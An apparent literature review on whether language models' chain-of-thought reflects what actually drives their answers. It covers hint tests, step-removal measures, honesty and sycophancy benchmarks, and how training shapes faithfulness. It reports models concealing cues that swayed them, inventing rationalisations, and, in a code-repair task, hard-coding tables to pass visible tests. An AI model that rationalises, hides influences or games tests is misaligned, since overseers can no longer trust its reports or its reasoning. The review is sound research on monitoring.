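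The influence here is the model's lean towards one answer, which its reasoning doesn't mention.

| Model | Thinking | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | No | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, 1,024-token budget | 0.04% |

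The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the same model with thinking off and on. Switching thinking on reduced the number of unfaithful pairs from about 89 to 2, which is the strongest evidence here that reasoning mode can make a model's explanations more consistent with its answers.

Higher accuracy could make the improvement look larger than it is. A model that answers both questions in a pair correctly can't count as unfaithful, so getting more answers right lowers the unfaithfulness rate even if the model reports no more of what influenced it. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the rate doesn't just measure accuracy, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 were similarly accurate but had quite different rates. But that comparison was made without thinking, so it doesn't show how much of 3.7 Sonnet's improvement came from higher accuracy.

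A pair also doesn't count if the model refuses to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was slightly higher with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. The researchers read the responses and found that the model had declined some questions for lack of information when its budget was small, but invented reasons to answer yes or no when its budget was large.

Another possible explanation for the contradictions is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, in which case it could be reporting its reasons accurately each time. The researchers think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the model's activations before it began to reason.

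### One set of weights in both modes

Three other sources compare the same weights with reasoning on and off. Each measures something close to honesty or self-explanation, but none uses a hint test.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests how models weigh conflicting sources. In one scenario, four sources in a workplace chat disagree about the share of customers a company keeps. An analyst supports one estimate with a description of the method and some statistics. In some versions, the statistics are impossible. The analyst reports a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% from a sample of 2,400 accounts, but the real interval would be about 73.3–76.7%.

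They measured the analyst's influence as

SPI = (ŷ − c)/(a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources that give one. If the others average 50% and the analyst says 75%, a model that answers 70% scores 0.8.

When asked to review the claim on its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible interval every time. In the group chat, impossible statistics gave the analyst nearly as much influence as valid ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with thinking on and off in four hybrid models. This table shows how much the analyst's influence rose when a description of the method and valid statistics accompanied the bare estimate:

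| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Thinking made three of the models more responsive to a professional presentation, but it didn't help any of them discount the impossible numbers. The paper reports that the scores for valid and impossible statistics were within 0.03 of each other for every model in both modes. (The baseline for a separate experiment in the paper has a larger gap for Sonnet 4.5, at 0.72 against 0.64, so the blind spot may be less complete than that figure suggests.)

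Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its traces on customer retention, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one trace, it called the interval suspicious and then decided to give the analyst's figures significant weight. A reader of that trace would see the model's doubt but might wrongly infer that it led the model to reject the estimate.

Javadov and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, could predict how their answers would change with more input. In one of four tasks, a model saw only a film's poster or only its plot summary, named the film's genres, and predicted what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing part. In the median case, the model predicted a change on 9.6% of films, but its answer changed on 70.1%. Across all four tasks, actual changes outnumbered predicted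 ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input.

One study ran its main experiments with thinking off, then repeated them with thinking on for two small Gemma 4 models, chosen because their thinking runs usually finished. Turning thinking on changed the gap between predicted and actual changes by a median of 0.2 percentage points. The models' claims that one input alone would have produced their answer were wrong 24.9% of the time with thinking and 25.2% without. Reasoning therefore did almost nothing for these two models' self-knowledge, though the study's other models might behave differently.

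The third source, xAI's model card for Grok 4 Fast, reports two relevant tests. MASK uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model states what it believes when pressured to lie. The sycophancy test measures how far accuracy falls, relative to its original level, when a user suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate.

| Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
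|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | 47% | 63% |
| Dishonesty on MASK, with an instruction to be truthful | 21% | 54% |
| Sycophancy | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Reasoning lowered dishonesty by 16 points without an instruction to be truthful and by 33 points with one. The instruction lowered dishonesty by 26 points with reasoning on, but only 9 with it off. A trace may give the model a chance to consider the instruction before it answers. The difference in sycophancy is small, and the card gives no sample size or margin of error for it.

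The sycophancy score is closer to a switching rate than a disclosure rate, since it shows how much the user's suggestion affects the model's answers but not whether the model admits it. The MASK score depends on whether the model's statements match its beliefs, and doesn't measure whether the model explains how it reached them. So xAI's results support the claim that Grok 4 Fast is more honest with reasoning on, but they don't show whether its explanations are more complete.

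### Disclosure without influence, and influence without disclosure

The distilled models and QwQ-32B in the experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues remain the clearest evidence that disclosing a cue and being guided by the reasoning do not always occur together. The experiment compared instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These were separate models, not one model with reasoning switched on and off.

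Each model answered questions about common sense, analytical reasoning and science both immediately and after reasoning. The distilled models changed their answers 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often rose sharply near the end of the reasoning, sometimes at the very last step. In Qwen3-32B, this probability was often flat, except on graduate-level science questions.

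Combining these measurements with a hint test gives four possible outcomes, and the experiment produced all of them:

| | Probability of the cued answer rises during the reasoning | Probability is high from the start |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue disclosed** | Some distilled models | QwQ-32B |
| **Cue not disclosed** | The same distilled models | Reasoning models |

For the distilled models, the rise looked similar whether or not they acknowledged the cue, so a reader couldn't have used the acknowledgements to tell which traces had guided the answer. QwQ-32B's acknowledgements were fairly accurate reports of an influence that had acted before the reasoning began.

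These curves are averages, and each point comes from forcing the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. If the prompt has just named an option, the model may be more likely to choose it in a forced answer than if it could keep reasoning. The flat curves are therefore weaker evidence that the trace had no effect than the rising curves are that it had one.

### How reasoning can raise disclosure and lower step necessity

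A hybrid model can disclose more with reasoning on and still depend less on each step, because the two scores measure different things.

Suppose a model is asked whether a mixed film review is positive or negative, and it answers "negative" with reasoning on or off. When the prompt adds that a famous critic considers the review positive, the model answers "positive" in both modes. With reasoning on, it writes that the review could go either way and that it will follow the critic. With reasoning off, it writes three steps about the review's praise and never mentions the critic.

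If we delete the sentence about the critic from the first response and ask again, the model can still follow the remark in the prompt and answer "positive". The sentence that disclosed the influence therefore wasn't necessary. In the second response, deleting the strongest piece of praise might leave steps that sound negative and change the answer. That step would then be necessary, even though the response never disclosed the influence that produced it.

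Length can also push the two scores in opposite directions. Extra sentences dilute step necessity, but they also give the model more chances to mention a cue, and one mention is enough. If each of n sentences independently had a 2% chance of acknowledging the cue, the disclosure rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

or about 18% for 10 sentences and 87% for 100. If exactly one step were critical in both cases, step necessity would fall from 10% to 1%. Real traces aren't this simple. Chen's team found that the undisclosing chains were the longer ones, and Young found no consistent relationship between a model's typical trace length and its disclosure rate. Length is therefore a possible cause of such a difference between modes, but not one to assume.

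The tests may score different text. Chua and Evans looked for disclosure in the reasoning models' full chains of thought, while the Grok step-removal test could edit only the visible steps. A model that mentions the critic in its hidden trace and then writes a short, conventional justification would score well on disclosure and close to zero on step necessity. Grok 4 Fast's two results with reasoning on, lower step necessity on film reviews and better honesty scores, are therefore compatible.

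In a discussion under *Inference-Time-Compute*, one of its researchers uses this difference to defend hint tests over truncation tests. A truncation test can never show that an explanation of 10 + 10 is faithful, because the model can answer without one, but a hint test can still check the explanation as long as a cue can change the answer.

The two scores might be correlated on tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning. In its summary, Anthropic notes that the questions in its hint tests weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and suggests that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning. Disclosure in those tests was lower on the more difficult questions, which is evidence against that suggestion so far. But a model can copy the hinted option on a difficult question without reasoning through it, so these tests can't show what would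 happen when the model needs its trace.

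## Whether training explains the differences

Basu and Chakraborty trace the differences between models to training. In their account, a model comes to need its individual steps when its developer uses reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, and a hidden trace without that training is decoration. Basu and Chakraborty rest this on pairs of models from the same company:

| Model | Step necessity, film reviews | Step necessity, mathematics |
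|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |

These gaps are far too large to be sampling error. But the models in each pair differ in size, training data and writing style as well as in the use of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, has 685 billion parameters, while the 32-billion-parameter model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained. The sufficiency measured for o4-mini is also implausibly low, which may point to unreadable replies, and several of the training labels are wrong.

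### Which models had reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning but made the smaller "distill" models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that these smaller models had supervised fine-tuning only, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) confirms this for the 7B and 8B versions, which learned from about 800,000 R1 samples. Basu and Chakraborty tested the 32B and 70B versions, so two of their three "RL-trained" models had no reinforcement learning of their own. Reinforcement learning may still have affected them indirectly, by shaping the R1 text they learned from.

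GPT-OSS-120B has the opposite problem. Basu and Chakraborty list it as a general-purpose model, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI trained it with "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3". With Grok 4 Fast's label corrected as well, the pattern falls apart:

| Model | Label in the study | Documented training | Reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
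| o4-mini | RL-trained | Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | Reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning on | Not RL-trained | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | RL-trained | Distillation only | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | RL-trained | Distillation only | 35.6% | 92.5% |

The first two rows come closest to a fair comparison in the study. Both models come from OpenAI and had reinforcement learning on reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B performs close to o4-mini on standard benchmarks, according to the model card. Yet their necessity scores differ by 88 points on film reviews and 77 on mathematics. The presence or absence of reinforcement learning can't explain these differences.

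Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much the models' attention to the written steps fell across the layers, and compared this with the fall when the steps were shuffled. A larger difference between the two falls is meant to indicate that the model processes the content of its steps. On grade-school mathematics, the difference was 7 points for both Qwen3-8B and a distilled 7B DeepSeek model, and 0 for Qwen3-0.6B. But Qwen3-0.6B still had 55% necessity on that task, so a model can depend heavily on single steps by the necessity measure and show no sign of processing their content by the attention measure. The attention results can't test the training claim either, because Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model are both distilled.

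### The same model before and after

*RFEval*, the benchmark that plants a flawed argument at the start of the trace, provides a better comparison. Han and colleagues scored published versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families, Xiaomi's MiMo and Olmo-3. The versions within each family differ mainly in their later training. A model passes a case if its responses are coherent and the planted argument changes its conclusion.

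| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning on verifiable answers to a fine-tuned model lowered the score by 13.7 points in one model family and 10.5 in the other. Han and colleagues say this can happen even when accuracy doesn't drop. Basu and Chakraborty cite the result as a reason to develop a new training method, but never reconcile it with their claim that reinforcement learning is what makes reasoning faithful.

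Reinforcement learning doesn't lower the score in every training recipe, since MiMo trained by reinforcement learning alone scored about the same as the base model. That version's score covers fewer cases, however, because the planted argument contradicted the model's own answer on 54% of questions, against 72% for the version with both kinds of training. The twelve models in the main comparison show no simple pattern either. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 73.3%, and is one of only two Qwen3 models that followed DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement-learning recipe, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GPT-OSS-120B, also trained by reinforcement learning, scored 27.5%.

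The MiMo scores for individual tasks suggest why the overall score fell. In mathematics, the version with both kinds of training passed 7.1% of cases, compared with 33.5% for the version with reinforcement learning alone. On legal questions, the version with both did better, passing 85.8% compared with 77.9%. Most failures in the benchmark were contradictions that appeared after the planted argument, and Han and colleagues think mathematics encourages "silent corrections", in which a model drops the bad argument without saying what was wrong with it. A model that gets better at mathematics may do this more often. If so, part of the fall reflects a model that is harder to mislead but doesn't explain its corrections. That is a real loss for a reader of the trace, but it isn't evidence that the model has stopped using its own reasoning.

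*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found a similar drift in models that take images as well as text. As reinforcement learning went on, the share of responses whose reasoning was correct and matched the answer fell behind accuracy. That measure involves no planted argument, so silent correction can't explain this drift.

### What a reward for the answer teaches

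The reward used for reasoning says nothing about how the model should reach its answer. For R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, it had two equally weighted parts: one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and gives each response an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

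where r is the response's own reward. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model answers a question four times. Two responses derive the right answer, one recalls it and surrounds it with irrelevant working, and one is wrong. If we ignore the format part of the reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. All three correct responses get an advantage of about 0.58, including the one with the irrelevant working.

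This doesn't mean that the training always weakens reasoning. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time when it works through the problem and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the reward will favour working through it. If both approaches succeed 95% of the time, the reward will favour almost neither. The effect should therefore depend on how hard the training questions are for the model. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer although the training didn't reward length. The simplest reading is that longer reasoning helped.

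But the longer responses included checks and alternative approaches. When a trace contains a second route to the answer, the model can lose any one step and still reach it, as the double calculation of 17 × 24 showed. Reinforcement learning on hard problems could therefore make a model need its trace more while making each step less necessary, whereas Basu and Chakraborty's rule predicts that each step would become more necessary.

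Some training recipes add a reward for the reasoning text. Han and colleagues applied one such reward formula, from an open reproduction of R1, to responses from four distilled models. Responses that contradicted themselves received an average reward of 0.67, and consistent ones 0.63, so the formula would not discourage contradictions. It can't have caused these contradictions, because the models never trained on it. Having another model judge the whole text may be worse. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Chua and Evans found such judging favoured unfaithful responses over faithful ones for every model and cue they tested, presumably because fluent rationalisations read well.

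### Recall against reasoning

The recalled answer in the group of four earns an undeserved reward and also lowers the advantage of the two derived answers. Had it been wrong, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0 and 0, and each derived answer would have had an advantage of 1 instead of 0.58. Recall therefore weakens the training signal that would have strengthened reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* and try to measure how strongly recall and reasoning each influence the answer.

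They used multiple-choice questions that a model already answered correctly, and interfered in two ways:

- To test the pull of the trace, they added a misleading line to the end of the model's own reasoning, such as a remark that a reliable expert suggests B, and let the model continue.
- To test the pull of memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate the question with a wrong answer, then asked it again.

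Each method changed some answers in every model. When the trace and the planted memory led to different wrong answers, some responses matched the trace and others matched the memory. The researchers also tracked the scores of the two candidate answers at each reasoning step. Sometimes the planted answer started with the higher score but fell behind as the reasoning went on. In other cases it stayed ahead throughout, and the reasoning did not change the outcome.

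Both kinds of interference succeeded more often on distilled models than on the models the paper calls RL-based. The distilled models were also more likely to write reasoning that ended in the planted answer, which the paper calls post-hoc explanation. The reasoning may not have been post hoc, though, because the fine-tuning could have steered it directly, and the answer might then have followed from what the model wrote.

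The grouping of the models is also doubtful. Four of the six "RL-based" models are from the Qwen3 family, and only the largest of those, Qwen3-32B, went through the full reinforcement-learning recipe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that Qwen3-8B skipped every reinforcement-learning stage. The contrast may largely reflect differences between model families, which can be large even when the type of training is the same. Qwen3-8B and the 14B model distilled from R1 are both distilled, but Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged a hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, against 54.3% for the 14B model.

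A second experiment avoids the problem by training one model, the 8B Llama distilled from R1, in several ways. The researchers then pitted a misleading line in the trace against a planted memory.

| Further training | Followed the misleading line | Gave the planted answer | Accuracy in the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuning on bare answers | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% |
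| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with forgetting | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% |

The last row shows FARL, the team's own method, which alternates reinforcement learning with training that makes the model forget memorised answers. The share of responses swayed by neither influence was 24% before further training, 48% after reinforcement learning and 57% after FARL.

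Wang and colleagues interpret the falling numbers as a shift towards reasoning. That seems right for the planted memory, but the misleading line is harder to interpret because the model's original reasoning was still there in full. If the line doesn't change the model's answer, the model may be relying on that reasoning, or its answer may already be fixed and depend little on the text. A corruption test counts changed answers as dependence on the trace, so it would score the same fall from 37.8% to 25.9% as a loss of dependence. The apparent conflict with *RFEval* is therefore partly a difference in how the same behaviour is labelled. Both studies are consistent with reinforcement learning making models' answers harder to change with planted text.

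### How errors in the training data teach a model to skip steps

Distillation has its own way of producing traces that the model doesn't use. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied it in transformers small enough to train from scratch many times. Each training example was a sum with one intermediate step, in arithmetic that wraps around at 97:

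2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model can get the 96 by *stepwise* reasoning, which uses the written 18 − 19, or by *skip-step* reasoning, which works directly from the original expression. On clean data, both methods always give the right answer. To see which one a model had learned, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

On clean data, the models learned to use the written step. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the written step takes one operation instead of the two needed from the original expression. They then corrupted some of the intermediate steps in the training data while keeping the final answers correct. Up to a certain error rate, the models still worked stepwise. Above that rate, they switched quite abruptly to skipping the step, because it had become a less reliable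 guide to the answer than the question. When the question took three operations instead of two, the switch happened at a higher error rate.

The switch also took time. A model trained with errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps first learned the format and then stepwise reasoning. It then became highly uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally it ignored the step. Its loss (the error that training minimises) fell throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement.

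The same effect could plausibly occur in large models. If a developer filters reasoning traces by their final answers, traces with a wrong step and a right answer stay in the training set, and the small models learned to skip the intermediate step from errors of this kind. But those models had three layers and only one intermediate step, and the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning. Distilled DeepSeek models also scored above 90% on step necessity in mathematics, which counts against this explanation if the scores are sound.

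The paper also claims that shortcuts in the question encourage skipping, but this claim is weaker. The researchers changed the task to (a − b) × c, wrapping around at 38, and looked at questions where c was 0, 2 or 19, which often make the answer 0. Replacing the written step changed the answer less often on these questions. But in this arithmetic, anything times 0 is 0 and anything times 19 is 0 or 19, so even a model that always used the written step would keep its answer after a replacement about half the time, compared with about 8% on questions in general.

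### Training a model to depend on its trace

If rewarding answers doesn't ensure that a model uses its reasoning, a developer could try to train for that directly. Jia and colleagues, for example, keep the sampled responses and the reward the same but change how the weights are updated, to make it harder for the model to learn a direct route from prompt to answer. In one version, the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt while the update is computed. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the change in the weights.

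The researchers first tested the altered updates on arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a small Gemma model learned to copy the guess, usually without mentioning it. The altered updates made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong. To check whether more than the wording had changed, the researchers changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. As ordinary training went on, the answer depended more and more on the prompt relative to the reasoning. Most of the altered updates prevented this shift.

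The results on other tasks were more mixed. In the code-repair task, every version of the model passed nearly all the visible tests and only about 32% of the hidden ones, because all of them learned to return hard-coded tables. Three of the four methods made the model much more likely to write the table in its reasoning first, where a monitor could see it. On competition mathematics, a 7B Qwen model trained without hints was as accurate with CoT Gradient as with ordinary training, and it followed wrong hints just as often when it met them later. What changed was disclosure. Explicit acknowledgements became rarer during ordinary training but held steady with CoT Gradient. (A looser measure, which reached about 90%, appears to count any trace containing the hinted value. That is a low bar, since a model following the hint will usually write that value as its result.)

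Basu and Chakraborty instead change the reward. Their method deletes a random step during training, rewards the model if its answer changes, and penalises it if the answer stays the same. A second version adds what they call a Lyapunov stability bound, meant to guarantee that training never reduces dependence on the steps below a set level. They tried both on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with 200 grade-school problems:

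| Training method | What the method trains for | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Correct answers | −0.343 |
| FARL | Correct answers, with forgetting | −0.331 |
| Step-removal reward | Step necessity | −0.141 |
| Step-removal reward with the bound | Step necessity | −0.129 |

The researchers conclude that their method "dramatically outperforms" the others, but the comparison is unfair if the reward includes a term for step necessity, as it seems to. If that term averaged 0.2, adding it to the first row would give −0.143 without any change in the model. The paper's caption describes the reward as measuring only task performance. If that is correct, the comparison is fair but doesn't show whether the steps became more necessary. The researchers didn't measure necessity after training, and they acknowledge that someone needs to.

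One number in the paper does bear on it, and it is discouraging. The bound applies to

V = average of KL( P(answer | question, all steps) ‖ P(answer | question, one step missing) ),

where KL is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. V is the paper's own stand-in for necessity. Over 50 training steps it stayed at 0.0000035, so deleting a step barely affected the model's answers. The paper reports that V never fell below the limit of −0.05. It couldn't have, because KL is never negative, so the guarantee would hold for a model that ignored its steps entirely.

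Even if training with this reward succeeded, the model might have earned it by becoming fragile. Mendi and Bent rewarded Qwen3-8B for changing its decision after they disturbed its reasoning, but their faithfulness tests showed no measurable improvement over the original model or over training for accuracy alone. They suggest that the model could raise its reward by depending on the presence of text in the reasoning block, regardless of its content. They also repeated the accuracy training with three random seeds, and the runs differed from one another more than the reward schemes did. Any comparison with one run per method, including Basu and Chakraborty's, could therefore reflect variation between runs. Han and colleagues also compared single published versions, but their evidence is somewhat stronger because two separate model families changed in the same direction.

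Some methods described as faithfulness training don't aim to make the answer depend on the trace. *FaithRL* (2026), for instance, rewards steps that the evidence supports, which should make a trace more accurate but won't necessarily create that dependence.

### What training can explain when the weights are the same

None of these comparisons involves one model in two modes. A hybrid model uses the same weights in both modes, so training can explain a difference between them only if it taught the model to respond differently to different prompts. The model samples its response from π(response | question, mode marker), and only the marker changes between modes.

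A marker in the prompt can make a large difference to accuracy. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason at a low, medium or high level depending on a keyword in the system prompt. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B scores 56.3% on the 2024 AIME at the low level and 95.8% at the high level. On MMLU, where the model needs less reasoning, the scores are 85.9% and 90.0%.

Reasoning mode also produces two texts, the trace and the reply, and developers may reward different qualities in each. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. A reply trained this way is written for the user after the model has done its reasoning. With reasoning off, the model has to reason in the reply itself. A model with extensive reinforcement learning could therefore write steps in its reply that hardly affect its answer in reasoning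 mode, because it learned to do the reasoning in the hidden trace.

This account fits Grok 4 Fast's film-review scores better than the claim that its reasoning mode lacked reinforcement learning. It doesn't explain why necessity in mathematics was higher with reasoning on, unless failed replies inflated that score. It is also a guess about Grok, since xAI hasn't said how it divided the training between the two modes or what it rewarded in the replies.

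The habits of the two modes can also mix. For instance, reinforcement learning in non-reasoning mode brought reasoning back into Qwen3's direct replies. Grok 4 Fast's two scores come from one finished model, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning widened, narrowed or didn't change the gap between its modes.
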